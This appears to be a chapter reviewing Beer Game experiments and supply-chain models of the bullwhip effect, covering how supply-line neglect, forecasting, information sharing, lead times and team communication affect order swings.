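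A market gives people more ways to correct their mistakes, since they can change prices as well as capacity. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) asked 122 students at MIT's business school to launch a new product in a simulated market. Each student played alone, as homework, with no time limit. Every quarter for almost ten simulated years, the student set a price and a target for production capacity, and capacity took an average of four quarters to adjust. A rival firm, run by simple rules, started from the same position.

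Sales grew by word of mouth, peaked when most potential customers had bought the product, then fell to the level of replacement purchases. Paich and Sterman varied the strength of word of mouth and the share of customers who replaced the product each quarter, from half to double their base values. Strong word of mouth makes the boom faster, and a low replacement rate makes the bust deeper. Each student was assigned five games, each in a different market, in varying order.

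They compared the students' profits with those of a deliberately naive rule. The rule sets its target at half of a forecast that projects the latest growth rate almost three quarters ahead, adjusts capacity for any backlog, and charges cost plus 25%. It makes no allowance for market saturation. On average, the students earned less than 24% of the rule's profit, and the rule beat them in 492 of 565 games.

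As predicted, strong feedback made things worse:

| Market | Students' average profit | Naive rule's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak word of mouth, frequent replacement | $605 million | $922 million |
| Strong word of mouth, rare replacement | −$121 million | $229 million |

The second market is less profitable for anyone, which is why the comparison with the rule matters. The students earned about two-thirds of the rule's profit in the first market but lost money in the second, so the harder market can't explain all of the decline.

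One student's log shows how the losses came about. The student did slightly better than average overall but met the most difficult market first. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million units in quarter 12. The student still had a backlog from the boom and kept raising the capacity target until it reached 5 million in quarter 16. Actual capacity peaked at 3.7 million in quarter 18, just as orders hit their lowest point. By quarter 21, when the student wrote "fire the CEO", the firm had lost $475 million.

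The students' mistake differed from the usual one in the Beer Game. During the boom, most built too little capacity because they hardly responded to growth. The naive rule projects demand almost three quarters ahead by using an exponent of 2.88 on growth. The students' average exponent was negative in the first game and had risen only to about 0.10 by the fifth. They also reacted too weakly to backlogs and were slow to cut capacity when the bust came. Like Beer Game players, they failed to allow for the time between a decision and its effect.

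The students improved from 13% of the naive rule's profit in the first game to 63% in the fifth, though average profit was no higher in the fifth than in the fourth. But they improved no more in the markets with strong feedback than in the others. Paich and Sterman explain this by saying that the students had learned roughly how big the market would get. The demand they expected before a game began rose from about 300,000 units to nearly 900,000, and they gave less attention to actual demand as they went along, even though the size of one market is a poor guide to the size of the next.

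That makes the experiment a hard test of learning, because no student was meant to play the same market twice. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the Beer Game improved significantly with practice, and they dispute the view that people lack the mental ability for such tasks. Better scores alone don't prove them right, since Paich and Sterman's students also improved their scores but didn't learn to handle strong feedback.

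### A task with no orders to place

The paper exercise about a factory that must replace lost stock removes almost everything in the Beer Game that could confuse a player, including weekly ordering, bookkeeping and the need to guess what a partner will do. Even so, fewer than half of the graduate students who tried it drew production rising above orders.

A correct answer needs little arithmetic. To replace the 4,000 units it loses, the factory could make 12,000 a week for four weeks, 1,000 a week more than customers now buy. A shorter, larger burst works equally well. Only one of the 225 students got the total right with a burst that didn't last four weeks, drawing 13,000 a week for two weeks.

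Sterman shows one answer in which the student drew the stock recovering even though production only matched orders, leaving nothing to refill the warehouse. People make the same kind of mistake about money in a bank account, greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and water in a bathtub, so the error is not specific to business.

People plan too little extra production on paper but order far too much in the Beer Game. Both results could arise because people haven't worked out how much extra they need. On paper they see no sign that they should add more, while in the game they see an empty shelf every week and keep ordering because they don't know when to stop. The exercise can't confirm this explanation, because the students drew a single plan and never saw it fail.

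### Managers who work with long delays

Most of these players were students. Farmers and ranchers might do better, because they live with delays of a year or more between a decision and its result. Turner and colleagues collected results from about ten years of Beer Games in two American teaching programs. One trained ranch managers and conservation professionals, who were 46 on average and usually had at least 15 years of experience. The other was a university honors college, where most players were undergraduates and the average age was 24.

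The records covered 64 teams. To find accounting errors, the researchers entered each team's orders into a computer model of the game and compared the resulting costs with those the team had written down. They dropped the 20 teams whose costs didn't match and kept 44, 38 from the managers' program and six from the honors college. The dropped teams included both good and bad performers.

The average team spent $4,802 in 35 weeks, 23.5 times Sterman's benchmark and more than twice the average in his experiment. The best quarter of teams averaged $1,410 and the worst quarter $10,143. The variance of factory orders was 294, compared with 72 in Sterman's games. Retailers spent about as much as his did ($412 against $383), but factories spent more than four times as much ($1,629 against $380), so the factory went from the cheapest position to the most expensive.

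Sterman's stricter screening may explain part of the gap, since it favored the better teams. If so, the widely quoted figure of ten times the benchmark understates how badly ordinary teams do. The players and their teachers also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of screening.

Experience did not help. The managers' teams averaged $4,988 in costs and the honors college teams $3,623, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). With only six honors college teams, the study could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that years of work with slow systems make someone good at the Beer Game.

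The two groups did differ in how much their factories brewed once stocks had recovered. Customers were buying 8 cases a week, but factories run by the younger group brewed an average of 5.2, while those in the managers' program brewed 13.8. Turner and colleagues suggest that older players stuck with the large orders that had got them out of backlog, or held extra beer in case their teammates did something unexpected. They also cite research on aging and decision-making. These explanations are speculative, since the groups differed in schooling and occupation as well as age.

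### Is the supply line the main cause?

Supply-line underweighting appears in many of these tasks, but this doesn't show that it is the main source of a team's costs. One way to find out is to change how one player orders and leave the other three alone. *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (Paine, 2021) tested this in simulation. All four players began with Sterman's average values, which cost the team $9,978 over 52 weeks. Paine then searched for the values at one position that would reduce the team's cost the most.

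| Position changed | θ | α | β | S′ | Team cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29 | $1,440 | 86% |
| Wholesaler | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 36 | $1,912 | 81% |
| Distributor | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 74 | $3,225 | 68% |
| Factory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 22 | $4,799 | 52% |

At three positions, the best player counts most or all of the supply line. This only partly supports the usual explanation, because Paine changed all four numbers together, so the whole saving can't be attributed to β. The desired total S′ also rose at every position and more than quadrupled at the distributor.

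The factory is a clear exception. With its best values, it ignores the supply line almost completely and corrects the whole shortfall every week, which would produce growing swings in a stage on its own. A likely reason is that the other three players were short of beer, and brewing too much ended the shortage sooner. The search method may also have stopped at a good solution and missed a better one. Edali and Yasarcan had found that a low β was best for a wholesaler with average partners, in games ten times as long, so the best weight seems to depend on the position, the partners and the length of the game.

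The savings shrank when Paine tested the tuned players with partners drawn from Sterman's 11 real teams, over 500 simulated games for each position. The retailer saved 46% and the wholesaler 25%. When the partners' orders also varied at random, with a standard deviation of 5 cases, the savings fell to 14% and 6%.

A desire for large stocks can't explain the swings, even though the game's costs encourage it. A case of backlog costs twice as much as a case in stock, so players have good reason to lean towards ordering too much. In Sterman's rule, a player who wants more stock has a higher S′, but the average S′ of 17 is modest. With demand at 8, a four-week lead time and a reliable supplier, a player with Sterman's average values would settle at about 9 cases in stock, fewer than at the start.

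Relative costs could still matter if players correct a shortage faster than a surplus. Sterman's rule uses the same α for both, so it can't describe such players, and fitting it to their orders could distort the estimate of β. The results for factories in the managers' program are consistent with this. After their stocks recovered, the factories kept brewing more than the distributors ordered (13.8 cases a week against 9.2). A player who follows Sterman's rule orders less than the forecast once stock is high enough, whatever the value of β. However, these figures are averages, and a few teams with very large orders could have produced them.

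## Models in which rational firms amplify orders

Sterman's explanation of the bullwhip effect rests on a mistake, the neglect of goods on order. In a rival explanation, every firm minimizes its own costs, keeps perfect track of its orders, and still passes on larger swings than it receives. The best-known version comes from Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. They start with a firm that has no reason to amplify, because it meets four conditions:

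- Demand follows the same pattern every week, so the firm has no need to forecast from past demand.
- Its supplier can always deliver, after a fixed lead time.
- Placing an order costs nothing.
- The purchase price never changes.

The cheapest policy for this firm is an order-up-to rule with a fixed target, under which its orders match demand. Lee and colleagues then drop the conditions one at a time, and each time the firm's orders become more variable than demand.

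### Updating a forecast

Suppose that busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. Lee and colleagues model this as

demand this week = d + ρ × (demand last week) + random error

where d is a constant and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a surge that carries over to the next week. Take a shop that sells 100 cases a week on average, with ρ = 0.5 and a three-week wait for goods. Sales jump to 110. The shop now expects 5 extra sales next week, then 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6. Its stock and supply line must cover those four weeks, so it raises its target by 9.4 cases. It orders 110 to replace what it sold and 9.4 to reach the new target. If sales then ease to 105, as expected, the target falls by 4.7 and the next order is only 100.3.

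Over time, the variance of this shop's orders is 2.8 times that of its sales. If goods arrived immediately, the ratio would still be 1.75. The shop knows exactly how demand behaves, and any other policy would cost it more. The model assumes that the shop can return surplus goods for free, which matters only when sales fall sharply. Its supplier sees an order of 119 and, mistaking it for demand, may base its own forecast on it.

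### Ordering in batches

If each order costs money, a firm saves by ordering less often. Procter & Gamble estimated that it spent $35 to $75 processing each customer invoice, as Lee and colleagues report in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a companion article for managers. Shipping a full truckload also costs less per case, and for most items a truckload can last a month or more.

The harm to the supplier depends on when its customers order. Suppose ten shops each sell an average of 4 cases a day, with a variance of 4, and each orders every fifth day. The variance of total daily sales is 40. If the shops pick their days at random, the variance of the supplier's incoming orders is 680. If they all order on the same day, it is 6,440. If two shops order each day, it is 40, the same as the variance of sales.

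Real firms tend towards the worst case because many run their planning software monthly, at about the same time. Some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. Procter & Gamble responded by reserving fixed delivery slots with its customers, such as the first and third Tuesday of each month.

### Competing for scarce goods

When a manufacturer runs short, it often divides its stock among customers in proportion to their orders. Suppose two shops each want 100 cases and the factory has 100. If both order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 67, and the other has the same reason to exaggerate.

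Lee and colleagues show that in equilibrium, where no shop can gain by changing its order alone, every shop orders at least as much as it would if supply were unlimited, and usually more. The factory's output is uncertain in their model, so a shop that exaggerates might receive everything it ordered. That risk limits how much shops exaggerate, unless they can cancel orders for free. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and many resellers cancelled once the rationing ended. Cisco wrote off $2.1 billion of inventory in 2001. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang write in *Comments on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"* (2004) that during the preceding boom, Cisco's customers had placed duplicate orders with its competitors and its salespeople had padded their forecasts.

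A manufacturer can remove the incentive to inflate orders by dividing scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. It can also restrict changes to orders. Under one common type of contract, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then buy the final amount.

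### Buying while the price is low

A shop whose supplier switches between a low and a high price does best with two stock targets, a higher one for when the price is low and a lower one for when it is high. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the shop raises its stock to 100 units when the price is low. It then orders nothing until its stock drops below 30 in the fourth period, and keeps it at 30 until the price falls again in the ninth. Its customers buy throughout, but the supplier receives one large order and then none until the fourth period.

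In the American grocery trade of the time, distributors bought ahead of need in about 80% of their transactions with manufacturers, usually because of a price offer. Steady low prices remove the incentive to buy early. A manufacturer that wants to keep its discounts can instead sell a large quantity at the low price and spread the deliveries evenly over the following months.

### How much a moving average amplifies

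Of the four causes, forecasting matters most for the Beer Game. Its effect has a simple formula, which Chen, Drezner and colleagues published in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000) and also derive in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. Their retailer follows an order-up-to rule and resets its target every week:

target = L × (average demand over the last p weeks) + safety stock

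L is the lead time. The retailer orders enough to replace last week's sales, plus any change in the target. Each week the newest figure enters the average and the oldest one leaves, so the average changes by the difference between them divided by p. The target changes by L times as much. With a constant safety stock, this gives

order = (1 + L/p) × (newest demand) − (L/p) × (demand p weeks earlier)

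If demand in one week is independent of demand in any other, the variance of the order is the variance of demand times the sum of the two squared coefficients:

variance ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In general, the formula gives the lowest possible ratio, because a retailer that also re-estimates its safety stock from its forecast errors varies its orders more. With a lead time of four weeks, the formula gives 3.88 (1 + 1.6 + 1.28) for a five-week average and 2.12 (1 + 0.8 + 0.32) for a ten-week average.

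With the five-week average, if customers buy 5 more cases than usual in one week, the average rises by 1 case and the target by 4, so the retailer orders 9 extra. Five weeks later, that week drops out of the average, and the retailer orders 4 fewer than usual. Only the ratio of L to p matters, so a retailer whose lead time doubles needs twice as many weeks of data to keep its orders as steady as before.

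This retailer is less obviously rational than the shop with ρ = 0.5. If demand is independent from week to week around a fixed mean, the best forecast uses all the available data, and the variance ratio falls towards 1 as p grows. In the model of Lee and colleagues, an optimizing retailer with ρ = 0 does not amplify orders. Averaging only the last few weeks makes sense for a firm that suspects the mean may have changed. This describes Beer Game players fairly well, since they don't know what customers will do and are right to suspect a change.

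### What sharing customer demand can remove

In a chain where each stage forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply. If every stage instead sees customer demand and forecasts from the same average of it, Chen and colleagues find that the formula for a stage's orders has the same form as before, with L replaced by the total lead time of that stage and all the stages below it.

The table applies both results to the lead times of the Beer Game. Each figure is the variance of a stage's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The figures for chains that do not share demand are minimums.

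| | p = 10, not shared | p = 10, shared | p = 5, not shared | p = 5, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 3.9 | 15 | 9.3 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 6.3 | 58 | 17 |
| Factory | 17 | 8.5 | 171 | 25 |

Sharing customer demand data stops the stages from basing their forecasts on other stages' forecasts. It doesn't help the retailer, who could already see customer demand. The chain still amplifies orders, because whenever the shared forecast rises, each stage has to order extra units to fill its supply line, and its order also includes the extra that the stage below has just ordered for the same reason. To remove this amplification, the stages would have to stop changing their targets with each week's sales.

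### The cause that the Beer Game leaves in

The standard game has no ordering costs, price changes or competing customers, which rules out three of the four causes. But Croson and Donohue point out that Sterman's players faced demand that was both unknown and changing, so the fourth, forecasting, remains possible. Lee and colleagues agree, from their own experience of the game, that players disregard beer on order, but they also offer rational forecasting as an alternative hypothesis for the swings.

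Forecasting alone can produce swings of about the right size. In one example, all four players count the supply line in full and set their target at 12 cases of safety stock plus the lead time multiplied by the average of the last five orders received. When customer demand steps from 4 to 8, the retailer orders 11.2 cases a week for five weeks and then 8. The wholesaler treats the surge as demand and orders 17 a week for five weeks, then only 5.4 a week for the next five. The distributor's orders climb to 27, and then it orders nothing for six weeks.

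| Highest weekly order (cases) | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterman's players (average) | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Five-week average of orders received | 11 | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| Ten-week average of orders received | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Five-week average of shared customer demand | 11 | 14 | 18 | 18 |

The close match in the second row depends on the choice of five weeks, but it still weakens Sterman's argument that oscillation, unlike amplification, comes from flawed decision rules. In a chain of forecasters, upstream orders boom and collapse even though each player remembers every case on order. When every player sees customer demand, the collapse disappears and a smaller surge remains.

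The forecasting explanation has more trouble accounting for the retailers' orders. From week 5 they saw an order of 8 cases almost every week, so a retailer using a five-week average would have finished adjusting by week 10. On average, Sterman's retailers placed their largest order in week 16. A defender of the rational explanation could reply that the wholesaler had run out of stock by then. A retailer who thinks the lead time has grown from four weeks to six has good reason to add another 16 cases to the target.

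The model also differs from the game in that its retailer minimizes its own cost, while the game scores players on the cost of the whole chain. A fully rational team would consider how a surge in orders affects the stages upstream, and might react to new demand more cautiously than the model's retailer does.

### Does the low β settle the matter?

Even though Sterman's fitted rule includes a forecast, his players' average weight on the supply line was only 0.34. This is less direct evidence of a mistake than it seems, because the rule holds each player's desired supply line fixed for the whole game, while a sensible forecaster would raise it when demand rises.

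A retailer might want 12 cases in stock whatever the level of demand. When this retailer places an order, the supply line holds 12 cases if demand is steady at 4, and 24 if it is steady at 8. In both cases the retailer orders what customers buy, so the correction term in Sterman's rule must be zero. With a fixed S′, 12 + 12β must then equal 12 + 24β, which is possible only if β is zero. The rule would therefore describe the retailer as ignoring the supply line, even though the retailer counts every case on order.

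Real games are rarely in a steady state, so the size of this bias in Sterman's estimates is uncertain. It probably doesn't explain all of the underweighting, because many people also failed the paper exercise about a factory, which told them exactly what demand would be. But a low β is weaker evidence of neglect when the player may have been changing the target.

### Different remedies

Lee and colleagues conclude that a company should train its managers if they amplify orders through misjudgment. If the managers are responding sensibly to their circumstances, training will change nothing, and the company should instead change those circumstances by sharing sales data, shortening lead times, staggering deliveries, stabilizing prices and rationing scarce goods differently.

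Sterman agrees that the distinction matters and illustrates it with petrol shortages. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, a driver in New Jersey whose tank was already three-quarters full joined a half-mile queue. Limiting purchases or letting people buy only every other day should shorten the queues if drivers like this are acting rationally, but if they are acting from fear, these measures may convince more people that the shortage is real and make the queues longer.

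Some remedies address both the rational and the behavioral explanations. A shorter lead time reduces the swings caused by forecasting and leaves fewer outstanding orders for players to forget. Letting one party, usually the supplier, forecast and order for several stages removes repeated forecasts, and that party can use software to track the supply line. Sharing sales data is a less certain remedy, since it should help forecasters considerably but not players who ignore the supply line.

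Companies also need a reason to adopt the remedy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why a retailer should share its sales data with a manufacturer who gets most of the benefit. In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Chen and Samroengraja model a factory with limited capacity and several retailers, and find that a policy that steadies orders to the factory does not necessarily lower the chain's total cost.

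### Evidence that could tell the two apart

Amplified orders alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, whether they come from a game or from company accounts such as those of the 4,689 American firms in Bray and Mendelson's (2012) *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*. For a broad class of ordering rules, *Characterization of the Bullwhip Effect in Linear, Time-Invariant Supply Chains* derives conditions that predict amplification from the rule alone, regardless of customer demand. A high variance ratio is therefore evidence about the rule a firm follows, but the firm may follow it out of habit, error or careful calculation.

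Records would be more informative if they included how much each player expected to sell and how long they expected to wait for goods. A researcher could then let the desired supply line vary with those expectations and estimate β again. If β rose to about 1, forecasting would explain the large orders, but if it stayed low, players would be neglecting beer they had ordered but not yet received.

An experimenter can also remove the reason to forecast by telling all players that customer demand is drawn from the same distribution every week, and what that distribution is. Players then can't use a surprising week to predict the next one. The four conditions under which a firm has no reason to amplify orders then hold, at least as long as suppliers deliver on time. The bullwhip effect persisted when Croson and Donohue did this, so forecasting can't be the whole explanation. However, some players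 may have ordered extra because they doubted their teammates, which is a different mistake from forgetting the supply line.

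## Human teams given more information or allowed to talk

A player in the Beer Game does not know what customers will buy, how much beer the other stages hold, or what their teammates will order next. In the early 2000s, experimenters began removing these uncertainties to measure how much each adds to the swings in orders. Some kinds of information steadied the orders placed near the factory. But players who could see the stock at every stage still almost entirely ignored the beer they had on order.

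### Demand that everyone understands

In their 2006 experiment, Croson and Donohue first gave players information about customer demand. Undergraduates in 11 teams sat at separate computers and could not talk to each other. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely regardless of the previous week's demand. Croson and Donohue explained this to the players and left it written on the board. Each player earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $20, based on where their team's cost fell between those of the best and worst teams, so even a team with no chance of winning gained by reducing its costs.

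These players had no reason to revise a forecast. Customers bought only 13 cases in the ten weeks from week 12, when 40 would be normal, but the slump gave no information about demand in the week after it. The teams also began with nearly the right amount of beer. In *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, Wu and Katok (2005) calculated that the best order-up-to target for this version of the game was 22 cases, or 18 at the factory. Each player started with 24 cases in stock and in the supply line, or 21 at the factory. After ordering slightly less in the first weeks, each player only had to pass on the orders they received.

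The variance of customers' purchases was about 7, while the variance of orders averaged 10.7 at the retailer, 18.6 at the wholesaler, 47.8 at the distributor and 58.0 at the factory. In 27 of the 33 neighbouring pairs, the upstream player's orders varied more than the downstream player's. From the wholesaler up, each stage multiplied the variance by between 1.5 and 2.1, almost the same as in Sterman's games (1.6 to 2.0), where most players didn't know customer demand. The two experiments differed in too many ways for an exact comparison, but knowing the demand seems to have done little to stop teammates from amplifying one another's orders.

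Croson and Donohue then estimated how much each of the 44 players cut their order for each extra case in stock and each extra case on order. Under the order-up-to rule, both numbers would be 1. The averages were 0.24 for stock and 0.03 for beer on order, and every player gave beer on order less weight than stock. Eighteen players tended to order slightly more when they had more beer on order. Only one player, a retailer, came close to 1 on both (1.10 for stock and 0.93 for beer on order).

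These estimates are stronger evidence than Sterman's that players forget the supply line. Demand rose in his experiment, and a player who sensibly raises their target in response can look like one who has forgotten the supply line. Here, players had no reason to change their target in response to demand.

Croson and Donohue also ran an informal session with members of a professional association of logistics managers, many of whom already knew the game. Their orders varied less than the students', but amplification still occurred in 75% of neighbouring pairs, and 15 of the 16 players underweighted the supply line. The 16 players came from four teams. Croson and Donohue had dropped a fifth team because its distributor and factory colluded, although it still had the worst result of the session.

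### Everyone's stock on the screen

A player may have a reason to give little weight to beer already on order. A wholesaler who can't see the distributor's stock doesn't know whether an order is in transit or stuck in a backlog. Croson and Donohue removed that uncertainty in their second condition, in which another 11 teams played the same game with a bar chart on every screen showing the stock or backlog at all four stages.

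The weight on the supply line hardly moved. It averaged 0.03 again, compared with 0.19 for stock, and 42 of the 44 players underweighted it. Yet orders became steadier, mostly at the two stages furthest from the customer:

| Variance of orders | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own stock visible | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| All stock visible | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |
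| Reduction | 6% | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Croson and Donohue suggest that distributors and factories used the chart to interpret the orders they received. If a distributor receives an order for 15 cases and the chart shows that the wholesaler is out of beer while the retailer has plenty, the order is probably a one-off refill, and the distributor need not expect another 15 next week. The chart helps the retailer much less, because its customers' purchases need no interpretation.

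The statistical evidence for the overall improvement is weak. Croson and Donohue report a one-sided p-value of 0.028, which is the probability of an improvement at least this large if the chart had no effect. A two-sided test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction, gives about 0.056. The test also treats the 44 players in each condition as independent, although the four members of a team affect one another's orders.

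Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, describe a repeat of the comparison with 484 students at two universities. They call the result a partial replication:

| | Students | Median variance, own stock visible | Median variance, all stock visible | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 88 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 0.056 |
| University of Texas at Dallas | 260 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
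| University of Wisconsin–Madison | 224 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

The median variance fell in all three samples, by 24%, 14% and 36%. The means are useless in the new samples because a few students placed enormous orders. In Dallas, the mean variance without the chart was 8,434, while the median was about 20. Some Dallas students played from home during the pandemic, which may have added noise, but the Madison students all played in person and also produced outliers. Sharing stock data probably steadies orders, though only modestly for the typical player. The replication did not test whether distributors and factories gain the most.

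### Looking up the chain or down it

If the chart helps players interpret incoming orders, they should need only the part that shows the stages below them. In *Upstream versus downstream information and its impact on the bullwhip effect* (2005), Croson and Donohue tested this with 96 MBA students. Players in seven teams saw only their own stock, those in nine teams also saw the stock of every stage above them, and those in eight teams also saw the stock of every stage below them.

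| Variance of orders | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own stock only | 10 | 43 | 87 | 182 | 81 |
| Own and upstream stock | 12 | 59 | 56 | 93 | 55 |
| Own and downstream stock | 9 | 21 | 32 | 57 | 30 |

Downstream data cut the average variance by 63%. Upstream data cut it by 32%, which could easily be chance, and the orders of retailers and wholesalers became more variable on average. Croson and Donohue conclude that companies should start by tracking stock close to the customer. This creates an incentive problem because the firms that hold the useful data gain the least from sharing it.

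Their evidence for the chain as a whole is weaker than they report. They give p = 0.044 for downstream data, but the test statistic printed with it (z = 1.348) corresponds to a one-sided p of 0.089. The result for distributors and factories combined is stronger, with a one-sided p of about 0.03.

Results also vary widely between small samples of teams. The factories that saw only their own stock had an average variance of 182 in this experiment and 58 in the 2006 paper, although Croson and Donohue describe the settings as identical. That difference is about as large as the biggest effect in either experiment, which was the drop in the factories' variance when they could see downstream stock.

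After the game, some of the players with upstream data said they were frustrated because they could see their suppliers making what looked like bad decisions and could not stop them. They also did not want to order less from a supplier who had run out, because they feared this would worsen their own shortage. Some factory players with downstream data could see that there was too much beer in the chain but had no way to remove it. One asked for the authority to place the other stages' orders as well. Croson and Donohue suggest that players may need the right to act on the information they are given.

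### Sharing retail sales

One way to inform the upstream stages is to show them what customers buy each week. Croson and Donohue (2003) tested this in *Impact of POS Data Sharing on Supply Chain Management*, using the same known and stable demand. ("POS" stands for point of sale, the shop's till.) Sharing the sales figures reduced the swings in orders at the upstream stages.

In theory, seeing the shop's sales figures shouldn't have made any difference to a rational firm. A factory that knows the distribution of demand and follows an order-up-to rule with a fixed target learns nothing useful from last week's sales. The figures may have helped real players see that customers were still buying about 4 cases a week, even when the distributor was ordering 20. With them, the factory player knows what the shop sold but must still guess what the distributor will order next.

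Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, found that sharing sales data did not necessarily help players who didn't know the demand pattern in advance. The data should be more useful when demand is changing, because upstream players can see the change before it has passed through several rounds of orders. But when demand followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, the data could distract them.

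This might happen to a distributor during the steep part of the curve. Suppose customers are buying 10 cases a week, and the wholesaler, who has run short, is ordering 16. The distributor has to fill that order and also plan for the week when the wholesaler has caught up. A perfect planner would combine the sales figure, the order and the beer already on its way, but a player with a minute to decide may focus on the rising sales and pay less attention to the other two.

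The experiments found nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Shared sales figures helped players who should not have needed them, and could distract those who should have found them most useful. The most likely reason is that stable figures keep players calm, while changing figures give them one more thing to react to.

### Shorter delays

Steckel, Gupta and Banerji also shortened the time that orders and deliveries take, and this did improve performance. Shorter delays give players no new information about what customers or teammates will do, but players don't have to look as far ahead and have less beer on order to forget. A stage that waits two weeks for its goods instead of four needs only half as much in its supply line.

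The stability condition for Sterman's rule shows that a shorter delay can steady orders even if players keep ignoring the supply line. Suppose a player ignores it completely but has a reliable supplier. With a four-week wait, orders eventually settle only if the player orders less than 45% of the shortfall each week. With a two-week wait, they settle as long as the player orders less than the whole shortfall each week.

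### Why good information can leave the order unchanged

In Sterman's rule, a player's order combines a forecast of the next incoming order with a correction for the gap between desired and actual stock. Sales figures and downstream stock data can improve the forecast, but they don't change the correction or whether the player counts the supply line in it.

Suppose a wholesaler wants 12 cases in stock, has 2, and has 30 on order, most of them stuck in the distributor's backlog. With upstream data, a planner can see that the distributor has run out and that a larger order would only add to the backlog. But a player who ignores the supply line considers only the 10-case shortage in stock. If that player corrects 26% of the gap each week, the average in Sterman's experiment, they add 2.6 cases to every order until the beer arrives, whether or not they can see the distributor's backlog.

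More data can even give such a player more shortages to react to. Suppose the retailer owes customers 10 cases, the wholesaler owes the retailer those same 10 cases, and the distributor owes them to the wholesaler. The factory player's chart shows three backlogs of 10, which add up to 30. But delivering 10 cases to the distributor would clear all three, because each stage would pass them on. If 10 cases have already left the factory, the factory doesn't need to brew any extra.

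A planner can calculate the supply chain's net inventory by adding up the beer on every shelf and in every shipping box, then subtracting only what customers are owed. Croson and Donohue's chart had no bar for beer in transit, so the factory player had to track it separately, which most players don't habitually do. Factory orders still became steadier with the chart, so for most players the benefit of understanding the distributor's orders probably outweighed the risk of overlooking beer in transit.

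An obvious remedy is to show players the supply line on screen, as Wu and Katok did for everyone in their experiment. When players had no other help, orders still became more variable in 17 of 24 neighbouring pairs. There was no comparison group without the display, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. In a questionnaire after the game, many players said they had trouble understanding what outstanding orders were.

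### Practice and ten minutes of talk

Wu and Katok mainly wanted to know whether players do better if they have practised or can agree on a plan. They recruited 192 people, mostly business undergraduates at Penn State, and told them that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely. Some had no practice, while others played a 20-week practice game in their own role and then moved to a new team. A third group practised by running a whole chain alone, walking along a row of four computers to place each stage's order.

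Everyone then had ten minutes to study the instructions and think about strategy, alone in half of the conditions and with their teammates in the other half. The teams then played 48 weeks of the game in silence. The table gives the median standard deviation of orders, which is the square root of the variance. The standard deviation of customer demand was 2.74.

| Practice | Team talk | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | All stages |
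|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.07 | 2.53 | 2.97 | 3.43 | 3.03 |
| Own role | No | 2.22 | 2.28 | 4.13 | 4.98 | 3.72 |
| Whole chain | No | 2.13 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.77 |
| None | Yes | 2.16 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 2.56 |
| Own role | Yes | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.30 |
| Whole chain | Yes | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 2.92 | 1.75 |

Practice alone made no significant difference. Players who had practised in their own role did slightly worse than those with no practice, and players who had practised running the whole chain did slightly better. Players can learn from practice how the chain responds to orders, but they still don't know whether their three new teammates have learned the same thing.

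With talk alone, the median fell from 3.03 to 2.56, which could also be chance (one-sided p = 0.19). Teams could agree on a plan but had little experience to base it on. Players in this condition rated the discussion's usefulness 4.9 out of 7, compared with 6.6 and 5.9 in the two conditions where players had practised first.

When players practiced on the whole chain and then talked, the median fell to 1.75, 42% below the condition with neither (one-sided p = 0.036). This amounts to a cut of about two-thirds in variance. Wu and Katok conclude that players need practice to gain the knowledge and talk to turn it into a common plan.

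The evidence that talk helps is stronger than the evidence that practice is needed. Talk lowered the median at every level of practice. Adding whole-chain practice to talk lowered it further, from 2.56 to 1.75, but with about eight teams in each condition, this difference fell just short of significance even on a one-sided test (p = 0.06). Wu and Katok excluded one extreme team from the condition with both practice and talk, but they report that including it does not change the basic results.

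Three of the seven teams that had more information and could also talk came close to a plan that hardly anyone would reach by chance. In this plan, the retailer orders 4 cases every week whatever customers buy, and its stock absorbs the changes in demand. The other three players order nothing until their stock runs out, then also order 4 cases a week. The stock lasts three weeks at the wholesaler, six at the distributor and nine at the factory.

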